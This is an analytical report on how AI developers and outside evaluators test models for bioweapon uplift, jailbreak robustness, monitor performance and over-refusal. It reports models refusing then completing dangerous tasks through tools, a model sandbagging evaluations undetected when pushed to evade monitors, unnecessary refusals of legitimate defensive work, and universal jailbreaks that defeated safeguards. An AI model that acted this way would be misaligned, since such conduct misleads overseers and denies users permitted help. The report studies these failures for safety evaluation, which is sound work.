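A trial can measure uplift directly by comparing people who have the model with people who don't. Such trials were rare until recently. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed a trial at only one of seven developers. In that trial, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some with a model without safeguards and some with only the internet.

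Anthropic has continued with trials of about this size. For Mythos Preview, it asked biologists with doctorates but no weapons experience to write a complete procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. The virus was difficult to make, but scientists had published how to do it. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Anthropic would have considered the result notable if people using the model averaged fewer than 1.8 of these failures.

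The 12 people who used a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and no one produced a complete procedure. They did significantly better than six people who had only the internet. Ten people who used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6 critical failures. Mythos Preview working alone as an agent averaged 4.0 over five runs, about the same as the people who used it.

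Mythos Preview met Anthropic's mark for known weapons in the expert ratings but missed it in the trial. Anthropic applied its CB-1 safeguards anyway. Differences between models are also hard to trust with groups this small. In an earlier trial, people using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than the 6.6 for its successor. The Opus 4.5 group may have done better because it had four days instead of three to fit in 16 hours of work, or the difference may be chance. Someone with a perfect written procedure would still have to do the laboratory work.

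Two larger studies published in February 2026 seem at first to contradict each other. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that models helped novices a great deal. The researchers, from Scale AI, SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley, gave 57 people eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, some taking as long as 13 hours. Ten participants with no science background answered written questions, alternating between using models and using only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and did longer tasks that involved programming, each under one of the two conditions.

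Access to models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a factor of about three and a half. The researchers describe this as a 4.16-fold improvement (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which OpenAI also uses, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with models, while experts without models scored 22.2%. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that allowed the comparison. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the researchers say the novices had ample time.

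On most of the tests, the best model working alone did better than the novices it was helping. In molecular biology, it scored 49% and they scored 25%. Novices would have done better by copying the model's answers than by trying to improve them. A trial with people can therefore understate what a more practised, or more trusting, user could achieve. The trial also found no uplift on one long virology task, probably because the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and finding that paper may be much of what a model contributes.

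Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of the participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. They inferred this from what participants wrote, which is weaker evidence than a deliberate test of those safeguards would provide.

The other study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, took place in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and assigned them at random to two groups. One group had the internet, and the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, running without their safety classifiers. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked through tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a gene-delivery virus as a stand-in. They received safety training and a set of goals,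 but no instructions. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) did so, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6.

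The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so the lack of a significant difference does not show that the models made no difference.

Other results suggested a smaller benefit. Of the people with models, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without, and the group with models finished about six days sooner. That group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked across the later tasks. When the researchers pooled the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that access to AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished,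 so it deserves less weight than the one they registered in advance.

The participants' experience helps explain the gap between this study and the one on computers. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them. OpenAI's four laboratory tests measure the ability to answer questions about a failed experiment, which is a different skill from rescuing one.

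The trial is still a poor guide to the danger from later models. Participants had used most of their time before GPT-5 became available on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, and newer tools make fewer of the sequence errors that held people back. Novices may also have become better at using AI since then. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. But other features of the trial made the work easier than it would be for an attacker, who would have to obtain the materials, set up a laboratory and join the separate tasks into one project. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, helped to fund the study and had a representative on its advisory board, though the funders had no authority over the design.

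## Testing whether refusals, filters and monitors hold

The volunteers in the laboratory trial used models without their safety classifiers. An ordinary customer who wants the same help has to get past several protections. Testers check these protections by looking for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help it would otherwise refuse. A jailbreak that works on one question may do little damage, but a universal jailbreak works on many different harmful requests. This makes it much more serious, because an attacker who finds one could use it to get help at every stage of a project.

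### The layers of a current system

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse harmful requests in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In case Astra answers one anyway, a fast classifier scans every conversation for messages on these subjects and passes them to a slower model, which compares the response with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while writing. If the activations suggest that the model is about to write something harmful, the system stops sending text to the user until a separate check decides whether to block it.

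In the remaining layer, OpenAI may review an account automatically, and sometimes by hand, if it reaches a set level of risk. OpenAI can then monitor the account more closely, ban it, or make Astra refuse a wider range of requests from it. These checks can catch an attacker who splits a harmful job into requests that each look innocent. In biology, OpenAI is less concerned about a single bad answer getting past one layer, because it expects an attacker to need repeated help with failed experiments, and each further request is another chance to catch them.

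Testers try each layer alone to learn which ones work. When the whole system blocks an attack, the model might have refused properly, or a monitor might have caught what the model should have refused. During tests of GPT-5.5, an earlier model, persistent experts got the model itself to give forbidden help with biology, but OpenAI reports that the reviewing model flagged the serious cases. Testers would have missed the weak refusals if they had looked only at the full system, yet testing the refusals alone would have made the system look more dangerous than it was. In a collaboration on biological safeguards, OpenAI switched off selected layers so that UK AISI could attack the parts separately.

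Testing the layers together is still necessary because they may fail on the same inputs. If refusals fail against 5% of attacks and the monitor also misses 5%, only 0.25% get past both when the failures are unrelated, but up to 5% could if the same disguise works against both. OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers to make them less likely to fail on the same attacks, but only a combined test can measure how well this works.

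### A procedure for the whole evaluation

UK AISI's Safeguards Team has proposed an order for this work. Its *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out five principles that form a step-by-step plan, with a template for developers to fill in. In outline, the developer should:

1. Define what the safeguards must achieve, including which harms they must prevent and which attackers they must stop.
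2. Set out the safeguards it plans to use.
3. Collect and document evidence on whether they are sufficient.
4. Plan how it will keep assessing them after release.
5. Justify its conclusion about whether the evidence and the plan are good enough.

Setting the requirement before testing makes it harder for a developer to choose one that its results happen to meet. The requirement also determines which evidence counts. For Astra, OpenAI wanted safeguards that would stop attackers from using the abilities that made the model Critical in cybersecurity. Single questions about hacking would be poor evidence that the safeguards do this, because the attacks take many steps.

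OpenAI asks evaluators to report which safeguards they tested, how they attacked them, and how much effort they allowed themselves. Evaluators may miss a jailbreak that a determined expert would find if they put in too little effort, and they can exaggerate the danger if they put in more than most real attackers could.

A developer cannot decide whether to release a model from a result such as "two experts needed 50 hours" alone, even if the test is well reported. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes a way to connect test results to that decision. It summarises an example safety case that UK AISI wrote with Redwood Research, MATS and MIT. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the example, a hypothetical developer asks red-teamers to attack its safeguards and estimates how much effort a malicious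 person would need to get past them. Because it is often impractical to test everything at once, the developer tests the parts separately and combines the results. It then enters the estimate into an "uplift model", along with findings from capability tests and threat modelling, to work out how much misuse the safeguards would deter and how much risk would remain.

Some invented numbers show how such a calculation could work. Suppose 100 people a year would try to misuse a model, and its help would raise each person's chance of causing a disaster from 1% to 3%. Without safeguards, the model would add two expected disasters a year. Now suppose getting past the safeguards takes 50 hours, and 80 of the 100 people would give up first. With only 20 people left, the model would add 0.4 expected disasters a year.

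A red team can measure the 50 hours, but the number who give up, 80, is a guess about people nobody has observed. If only 40 gave up, the model would add 1.2 expected disasters, three times the original estimate. The calculation is still useful because the developer has to state that guess, and critics can then dispute it.

The estimate can also become outdated in a day, because if someone posts a working jailbreak online, other attackers no longer need 50 hours. The developer in AISI's example therefore keeps measuring the risk after release, by continuing to test or by running a bounty programme that pays outsiders to report jailbreaks. If the risk becomes unacceptable, the developer strengthens the safeguards or changes how it offers the model. A bounty programme that receives few or no reports is only weak evidence of safety, since people who find a jailbreak may prefer to use it, sell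 it or publish it.

### Fixed prompts and attackers that adapt

The simplest attack test is a fixed set of adversarial prompts. Developers can quickly repeat it on every new version to check that old weaknesses have not returned. To build one for Astra, OpenAI had other AI models, including one called GPT-Red, write prompts designed to get past earlier GPT models. It then gave the prompts to each model without the monitors that protect it in normal use. The table shows the percentage of attacks that each model refused.

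| Type of request | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | 95% interval for Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% | 95.6–98.7% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% | 96.8–99.5% |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 94.7% | 92.5–96.8% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% | 96.9–99.5% |
| Cyber | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% | 88.4–94.4% |

These percentages are shares of a deliberately difficult set of attacks, so they don't measure how often Astra refuses harmful requests from ordinary users. Judging by the width of the intervals, each category had roughly 350 to 400 prompts, which would mean that about 30 of the cyber attacks got past Astra's refusals.

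The improvement over the older models is probably smaller than it looks. The attackers wrote their prompts to defeat earlier models, and OpenAI says it expected those models to do badly. A fairer comparison would also include attacks written to defeat Astra.

A model trained to refuse one attacker's prompts may learn to recognise that attacker's style and remain vulnerable to others. OpenAI therefore took half the prompts in each category from a held-out attacker, whose prompts it had not used in training. The table combines both halves, which could hide a difference between them. If Astra had refused every cyber prompt from the attacker used in training, an overall failure rate of 8.5% would mean it failed on 17% of the held-out attacker's prompts.

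Real attackers read a refusal and try something else. OpenAI's multi-turn tests imitate this with automated attackers that question the model and change their approach during the conversation based on its answers. The company based the tests on its internal red-teaming and did not use them in training. It reports that Astra resisted the attacks better than earlier models did, and regards this as promising evidence that the training works against unfamiliar attacks.

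### One success in a hundred attempts

For the multi-turn tests, OpenAI reports the worst case over n attempts, meaning the defence succeeds only if it prevents harmful help in all of them. This suits misuse testing better than an average does, because an attacker who gets one working answer has succeeded, even after 99 failures.

If each attempt to bypass a safeguard independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that the safeguard survives n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. A safeguard that fails 1% of the time has about a 90% chance of surviving 10 attempts, about a 37% chance of surviving 100, and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500. To have a 90% chance of surviving 100 attempts, it would need a failure rate of about 0.1%.

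Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure may be higher or lower. Suppose an attacker has 100 disguises for a request, one of which always works while the rest never do. A random attempt still succeeds 1% of the time, as before, but an attacker who tries each disguise once is certain to succeed. An attacker who picks one disguise at random and repeats it 100 times has a 99% chance of failing every time.

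Attackers also learn from their failures, which makes later attempts more likely to work. Once they find a universal jailbreak, almost all their later requests may succeed. Bans make repeated attempts harder. If OpenAI closes an account after ten suspicious requests, the attacker needs ten accounts to make 100 attempts, and each new account could expose them. A test that measures only the model's refusals misses the effect of bans.

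Averages over scenarios need the same care. The testing company Gray Swan tested Astra against a related danger, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. According to OpenAI, the attacker's estimated chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts, averaged over the scenarios, was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An average of 8.5% could mean that every scenario carries a small risk, or that most are safe and a few fail almost every time. An attacker would much prefer the second, because they could learn which scenarios to target.

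### Searching for new jailbreaks

Tests of known attacks can miss new ones, so developers also search for jailbreaks by machine and by hand. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100 chips, or about 80 years on a single chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. It estimates 200,000 GPU-hours for Astra, but that figure covers only part of the search and leaves out the computing that the attacking models used, so it is not evidence that OpenAI searched less thoroughly. The company also says that its newer attackers find more with the same amount of computing.

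In these searches, OpenAI's testers attacked Astra together with its other safeguards. Unlike customers, they could read its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) and the internal rules its safeguards enforce. Old cyber jailbreaks, and systematic variations on them, did not lead to a successful attack on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working exploits. But testers looking for new methods found further jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI responded with fixes, which it says it is still testing.

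Four private red-teaming organisations also attacked Astra's safeguards, using people and automated tools. OpenAI told them which layer had blocked an attempt so they could concentrate on the weak points. OpenAI first assessed how much forbidden behaviour a jailbreak unlocked, and then whether the model was still good at the task. The second check matters because disguising a request can confuse a model so badly that its answers become useless. For cyber jailbreaks, OpenAI measured this loss of ability with ExploitBench.

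None of the four organisations found a jailbreak that met these criteria, though they may have found some that fell short of them. OpenAI does not say in its summary how many hours they spent, so readers cannot tell whether the safeguards withstood a few days of attacks or several months. OpenAI's own team did find new jailbreaks in Astra, but that team had more information, and the company does not say whether those jailbreaks met the same criteria.

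### Refusals of legitimate work

A system that refused everything would pass every test described so far, so evaluators also count how often safeguards block harmless requests. In OpenAI's biology tests, the safety score rose from 0.943 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.998 for Astra on severe requests, and from 0.911 to 0.970 on dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. But the score for answering harmless requests fell from 0.989 to 0.978, which means unnecessary refusals roughly doubled, from 1.1% to 2.2%.

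SecureBio found the same pattern with its own test, BioTIER. Astra and its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought they should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. They also refused 4.7% of the harmless ones, up from 1%. BioTIER counts a reply as a refusal if it avoids the substance of the question. The other replies can vary a great deal in how dangerous they are, so the remaining 17.1% does not measure how much serious help got through.

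OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as both safer than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to refuse harmless requests. The biology results from these tests don't match that description, though it may be true across all subjects. In cybersecurity, the changes were small and mixed. On a scale from 0 to 1, Astra's average safety score fell from 0.983 to 0.970 on conversations from real use, and rose from 0.985 to 0.997 on the more realistic of two sets of agent tasks.

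OpenAI tested the monitors on borderline and high-risk conversations from real traffic, cases from its investigators, and synthetic examples. OpenAI describes the reviewing model's performance as comparable to GPT-5.5's. A score on these examples measures how well the monitor handles hard cases, but not how many innocent people it will interrupt.

That number depends on how rare misuse is. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 conversations in a million are harmful and a monitor catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would catch 95 harmful conversations and flag nearly 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. Any search for rare misuse has the same difficulty, which is a good reason to review an account before banning it. OpenAI acknowledges that acting against whole accounts is a "coarse tool" that may catch people doing valuable defensive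 work.

This problem is worst in cybersecurity, because defenders often need the same help as attackers. A company that hears of a flaw in its software may need a proof-of-concept exploit, a working demonstration that the flaw is real, before it takes engineers off other work to repair it. An attacker could use the same demonstration to start an attack. Before Astra's release, OpenAI warned that its safeguards would at first cause more friction than it ultimately wanted, and that they might interrupt long tasks not directly related to security.

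OpenAI lets users approved through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme use Daybreak Blue, a setting with fewer refusals for authorised defensive work. Organisations can apply for their teams, and individuals can apply after verifying their identity. OpenAI measured how often its models completed authorised defensive work with and without this setting.

| Work | GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, ordinary access | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
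|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating a proof-of-concept exploit | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Cyber red-teaming | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

With Daybreak Blue, both models also completed all the tasks in finding, analysing and patching flaws. A defender with ordinary access gets almost no help from Astra with proof-of-concept exploits, even though Astra is much more capable at hacking than the other model.

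Daybreak Blue leaves some restrictions in place. With the setting on, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a separate test of arbitrary cyber requests, many of them outside the programme's purpose. OpenAI takes this as a sign that the remaining safeguards work.

Vetting shifts some of the risk from the model to the people who hold the accounts. An attacker who steals a defender's login gets past most of the refusals without a jailbreak. OpenAI lists compromised accounts among the threats it plans for, and requires individual members to turn on extra account security before they can use Daybreak Blue. Vetting also favours people who can prove who they are and where they work, which may be harder for a volunteer who maintains free software than for a bank's security team. OpenAI runs a similar programme in biology for vetted organisations.

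### Has every safeguard failed?

UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards before its release and found a universal jailbreak. According to OpenAI, it worked on every malicious cyber request the company supplied, including agentic tasks that ran over many turns. Experts needed six hours to develop the jailbreak. They also built a custom harness that kept it in place throughout a long task and reused it for each new request. OpenAI cites this as a reason to test safeguards against attackers with good tools, since a test with simple prompts could have missed how severe the problem was.

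OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not verify the final version because the copy it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI reports that the version it released blocked every confirmed high-severity cyber jailbreak from its other outside testing campaigns. Those jailbreaks were different from UK AISI's, so this result does not show that the released version would have blocked UK AISI's too.

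GPT-5.6 had similar problems. According to the security vendor Penligent's summary of OpenAI's system card, UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. The jailbreaks seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI fixed the ones UK AISI reported, but UK AISI expected further searching to turn up similar ones.

These results fit a wider pattern, as AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found universal jailbreaks in every system the institute had tested since it began testing in November 2023. The simplest interpretation is that safeguards do not work. A developer that relies on them to make a dangerous model safe is relying on something that outside experts have defeated every time. Only one person needs to find a universal jailbreak. Once that person shares it, a novice can use it without repeating the six hours of expert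 work, until the developer notices and fixes the weakness.

The same evidence can be read more favourably if the time and skill needed to break a safeguard matter more than whether anyone can break it. Banks use safes that a skilled burglar can open, because the delay deters some burglars and gives the police time to catch others. OpenAI takes this view of its own work, and tries to make universal jailbreaks hard to find because it thinks some will probably exist for any model of this type. It said its aim for GPT-5.6 was to make malicious use "at scale" harder.

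Safeguards have improved on this measure. AISI reports that the expert time needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government announcement, describes this as an increase from minutes to several hours.

The improvement varies by type of harm and by company. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Xander Davies of UK AISI said that his team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse, but only about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. He attributed the difference to companies' investment in protecting a narrow set of subjects. This is also how a model can look robust in its system card and still produce offensive text for users within hours of release. He also said that jailbreaking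 took about 30 minutes for some companies' latest models and about five hours for others. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes the institute as saying that such gaps usually depend on "how much company effort and resource" goes into the defences.

Effort is the better measure, but the current figures are reassuring only for some kinds of attacker. A 40-fold increase from ten minutes still brings the time needed to less than seven hours. That may stop a novice who works alone and has no jailbreak to copy, but it would hardly delay an intelligence service or a well-funded criminal group.

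Most individual attackers would need more hours than UK AISI reports, because its testers are unusually skilled and in some tests have had inside information and no bans to avoid. But far more people can attack a released model than one institute employs, and only one of them has to succeed. How long that takes, and how quickly the developer then fixes the weakness, probably matters more than how long a single team needs before release.

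OpenAI's published results for Astra do not show whether the effort is still rising. They are mainly refusal rates and GPU-hours, which cannot be converted into the hours of expert work that UK AISI measures.

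## What outside evaluators are given, and how independent they are

An outside evaluator can test only what the developer supplies, for as long as the developer allows, and this limits what its results can show. For example, UK AISI could not check the final cyber safeguards on GPT-5.5 because the copy it received was faulty, whereas OpenAI's own testers could have loaded another copy and continued.

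The table compares a developer's own testing with the usual terms for an outside evaluator before release. Individual agreements vary.

| | Developer | Outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Model versions | Any checkpoint, plus helpful-only versions made for the purpose | Checkpoints the developer supplies, sometimes with a helpful-only version |
| Safeguards | Can switch any layer on or off | The developer sets them, often with filters off for capability tests |
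| Internal documents | All of them | Usually few |
| Reasoning traces | Yes | Sometimes |
| Time | The whole of development, and after release | From less than a week to several weeks |
| Who pays | The developer | The developer, the evaluator's own funders, or taxpayers |
| Who chooses the questions | The developer | Usually the evaluator |
| Who may publish | The developer | Often the evaluator, but some need the developer's permission |
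| Who can delay a release | The developer's leadership | The evaluator can only advise |

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) surveyed public evaluation reports and found that outside evaluators often receive little technical information and cannot verify much of it. OpenAI's leadership used an internal report in deciding that GPT-6 Astra's safeguards were good enough for launch. The system card only summarizes that report, because the full version includes details that might help attackers. OpenAI also wrote three detailed scenarios for biological attacks and showed them only to selected outsiders.

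### Which version the evaluator receives

SecureBio's tests of two successive OpenAI models show how much an evaluator's findings depend on the version it is given. In April 2026, SecureBio received two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off, but the model still had the refusals it had learned in training. On ABLE, a set of nine tasks from a protein-design project, it refused so often that SecureBio could conclude little from the remaining attempts. In the planning task, it stated a refusal in every run.

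For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also supplied a helpful-only version. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* compares it with the version meant for launch on a task about DNA synthesis screening, the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders to catch dangerous sequences. The launch version refused the task outright, so testing it alone would have taught SecureBio almost nothing about the model's ability to do it. The helpful-only version set a new high score and got past a commercial screening program in most attempts, though by a known method that an attacker would find inconvenient.

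SecureBio's staff also noticed that GPT-5.5 sometimes said it could not help with a dangerous task, then suggested a supposedly harmless alternative that answered the original request. In some runs, it refused and then kept using its tools until it had partly or fully completed the task. Counting these responses as refusals would have overstated how well the safeguards worked.

Reasoning traces, or chains of thought, can help an evaluator tell a refusal or a deliberately poor performance from a real lack of ability, but they may be becoming less useful for this. OpenAI found that Astra, when pushed to evade its monitors, could underperform in evaluations without being detected. An evaluator who finds nothing suspicious in Astra's reasoning therefore has less reason to be reassured than with earlier models, though the finding does not show that Astra hides its abilities unprompted.

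### Levels of access and assurance

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access and match them to three standards in the code.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be suitable | Standard in the EU code |
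|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a model with low risk | "best practice" |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in capability | "the state of the art" |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step-change in capability, or a release that depends on the results | "more innovative" |

An evaluator with black-box access can send the model requests and read its answers, sometimes along with its reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it gives each possible next word. White-box access lets the evaluator examine all the internal calculations and retrain the model, for example to test whether a little extra training brings out a dangerous skill.

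SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were black-box by these definitions, because Charnock and colleagues count querying a helpful-only model as black-box access. But SecureBio found out what GPT-5.6 Sol could do on the screening task only by testing the helpful-only version. A reader therefore can't tell from the access level alone whether the evaluator could get past the model's refusals.

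The labels can also mislead because companies use them differently. OpenAI describes the access it gave four private red-teaming organisations as "grey-box" because they could see which layer of Astra's safeguards had blocked an attack. That information is useful, but OpenAI does not mention any view of the model's internal workings, so on Charnock and colleagues' scale the access would probably count as black-box with some extra information.

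An evaluator could have white-box access to a model and still not know whether the company follows its own release rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes broader audits, in which outsiders use non-public information to check a company's claims about safety and security. It also proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence each audit justifies.

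At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mainly cover one system. AAL-1 reflects the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all leading developers. They recommend that the most advanced companies move soon to AAL-2, at which auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's claims and examine risks across the whole company. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Brundage and colleagues say that neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

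Since AAL-1 is the best current practice, SecureBio's tests of single models and the outside review of OpenAI's gpt-oss experiments are at or below it. Researchers who spend months inside a company could come closer to AAL-2 if they look beyond one system. These placements are approximate, because the evaluators did not grade their own work on either scale. Several people who proposed the assurance levels work for evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which could gain business if companies adopted them.

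### How long the evaluators get

Charnock and colleagues describe evaluation periods ranging from no time before release to more than 20 business days. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Anthropic figures cited by Charnock and colleagues. SecureBio reports that it had access to GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, a period of eight days that included six weekdays. The outside reviewers of the gpt-oss work had several weeks, but they did not have to run the experiments.

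In eight days, SecureBio ran four sets of knowledge questions, a test of refusals and two sets of agent tasks on GPT-5.5. Three of its scientists also spent about 22 hours talking with the model. SecureBio did not systematically try to jailbreak the model, and said it was uncertain whether the safeguards would hold against a highly motivated user.

A short test can find a serious weakness, as UK AISI's six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5 shows, but when it finds nothing, the evaluator may have run out of time. With more time, evaluators can design tests for a particular model, fix bugs in their own software and rerun tests that gave surprising results. They can also retest the safeguards after the developer changes them.

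Giving evaluators more time requires the developer to assign staff to help them and may force it to postpone its launch. The pressure to keep testing short is therefore greatest just before release, when outsiders finally have something close to the finished model.

### The same virology questions, run twice

OpenAI and SecureBio both tested Astra on the Virology Capabilities Test and published three different scores between them. The table adds a fourth, calculated from OpenAI's figures, so that the two organisations' results can be compared on the same basis.

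| Tester | Treatment of refusals | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No credit | 55.8% |
| OpenAI | Counted as right | 63.1% |
| OpenAI (calculated) | Left out | About 60% |
| SecureBio | Left out | 57.8% |

The gap between OpenAI's two published scores is the share of questions that Astra refused, about 7.3%, or roughly 24 of 322. Astra answered about 180 of the other 298 correctly, so its score without the refusals is about 60%. This assumes that OpenAI gave no credit in its lower score for any question it classed as a refusal.

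SecureBio's score is still more than two points lower than OpenAI's when refusals are treated the same way, so the treatment of refusals explains only part of the difference. SecureBio tested a pre-release checkpoint, and later training may have changed the model slightly. It also switched off the production safety classifiers, and the two organisations may have used different methods to identify refusals.

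The harness may matter too. SecureBio's report on GPT-5.6 Sol gives separate scores for runs without Codex, OpenAI's software for running its models as agents. Chance is a less likely explanation, because both organisations used the same questions. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 on those questions at least ten times and reported a score of 52.0% with a margin of only 0.3 points, though it may have run Astra fewer times.

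It isn't clear which version of Astra did better. OpenAI's summary of the SecureBio results does not give the number of questions the checkpoint refused. If the checkpoint refused none, SecureBio's score would have been 57.8% under any of the three methods. That would be two points above OpenAI's score when refusals get no credit, and more than two points below OpenAI's score when refusals are excluded.

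All the scores are well above OpenAI's threshold of 31%, so the choice among them does not affect how OpenAI classified the model. The choice would matter for a model that scored close to the threshold.

SecureBio's other tests are more informative than a second virology score. On questions about especially dangerous human pathogens, Astra scored 65.9%, close to the 66.5% scored by the older GPT-5.6 Sol. On World Class Bio, which covers knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, Astra scored 61.6% and Sol scored 67.6%. OpenAI had attributed the large rises in some of its own biology scores mostly to refusals. SecureBio's results fit that explanation, because they exclude refusals and show no general improvement in biological knowledge.

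Astra did better on some practical tasks. Its pre-release checkpoint and helpful-only version were the first models to produce plausible protein designs within the limits of SecureBio's design task. On the DNA screening task, the helpful-only version scored 0.728, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.726. One of its answers was the first to receive full marks for both the strategy and the result, but SecureBio's experts doubted that it would be efficient or reliable in practice.

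Another comparison shows why the evaluator's full report matters. ReproBAIT tests whether an agent can rebuild a biological AI tool from the paper that describes it, and measures how much of the original tool's performance the agent recovers. OpenAI's system card gives 83% for the helpful-only Astra and 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol "across the same six tasks". SecureBio's earlier report gave GPT-5.6 Sol an average of 82%. The two figures for GPT-5.6 Sol may come from different tasks or different versions of the model. Astra's improvement is 14 points if the system card's figure is the right comparison, and one point if SecureBio's is.

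### Money, methods and the right to publish

In its published principles, SecureBio says it asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and takes no money from others. It discloses which arrangement applies and refuses any funding that depends on the results. It also chooses its own methods. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance out of the model, but SecureBio decided how to run the tests.

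SecureBio keeps some of its questions secret from everyone outside the organisation. It regularly compares models' scores on these with their scores on the questions it has shared. A model that does much better on the shared questions may have seen them in training. SecureBio gives developers only summary scores, so they can't work out which questions a model got wrong and train it on those.

A developer can read SecureBio's report before publication and identify confidential business information for removal, but it cannot have a result removed for being unfavourable. SecureBio says whether any removals affect its conclusions. It also withholds information that could help an attacker, whether or not the developer asks. Its policy is to publish its own report or statement alongside the developer's when disclosure is appropriate, so that readers do not have to rely on the developer's summary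 of its findings. Other evaluators also publish their own accounts. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, for example, describes that firm's cyber tests.

Anthropic's terms appear to conflict with this policy. Anthropic sorts its outside evaluators into three tiers, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, where evaluators do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio says it follows its principles in every assessment. It could still do so if Anthropic always gave permission, but an evaluator that needs permission cannot promise readers that an unfavourable report will be published.

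Even an evaluator that takes no money from a developer depends on it for an invitation to test the next model, and a developer that disliked the last report could choose a more lenient evaluator. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard terms that would make it harder to choose evaluators this way. They would also require auditors to disclose financial relationships, impose waiting periods on people who move between auditors and AI companies, and explore ways of paying auditors that do not depend on the companies they inspect. A government institute has its own budget, but it too needs the developer's cooperation to see a model before release.

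### Are outsiders worth the risk?

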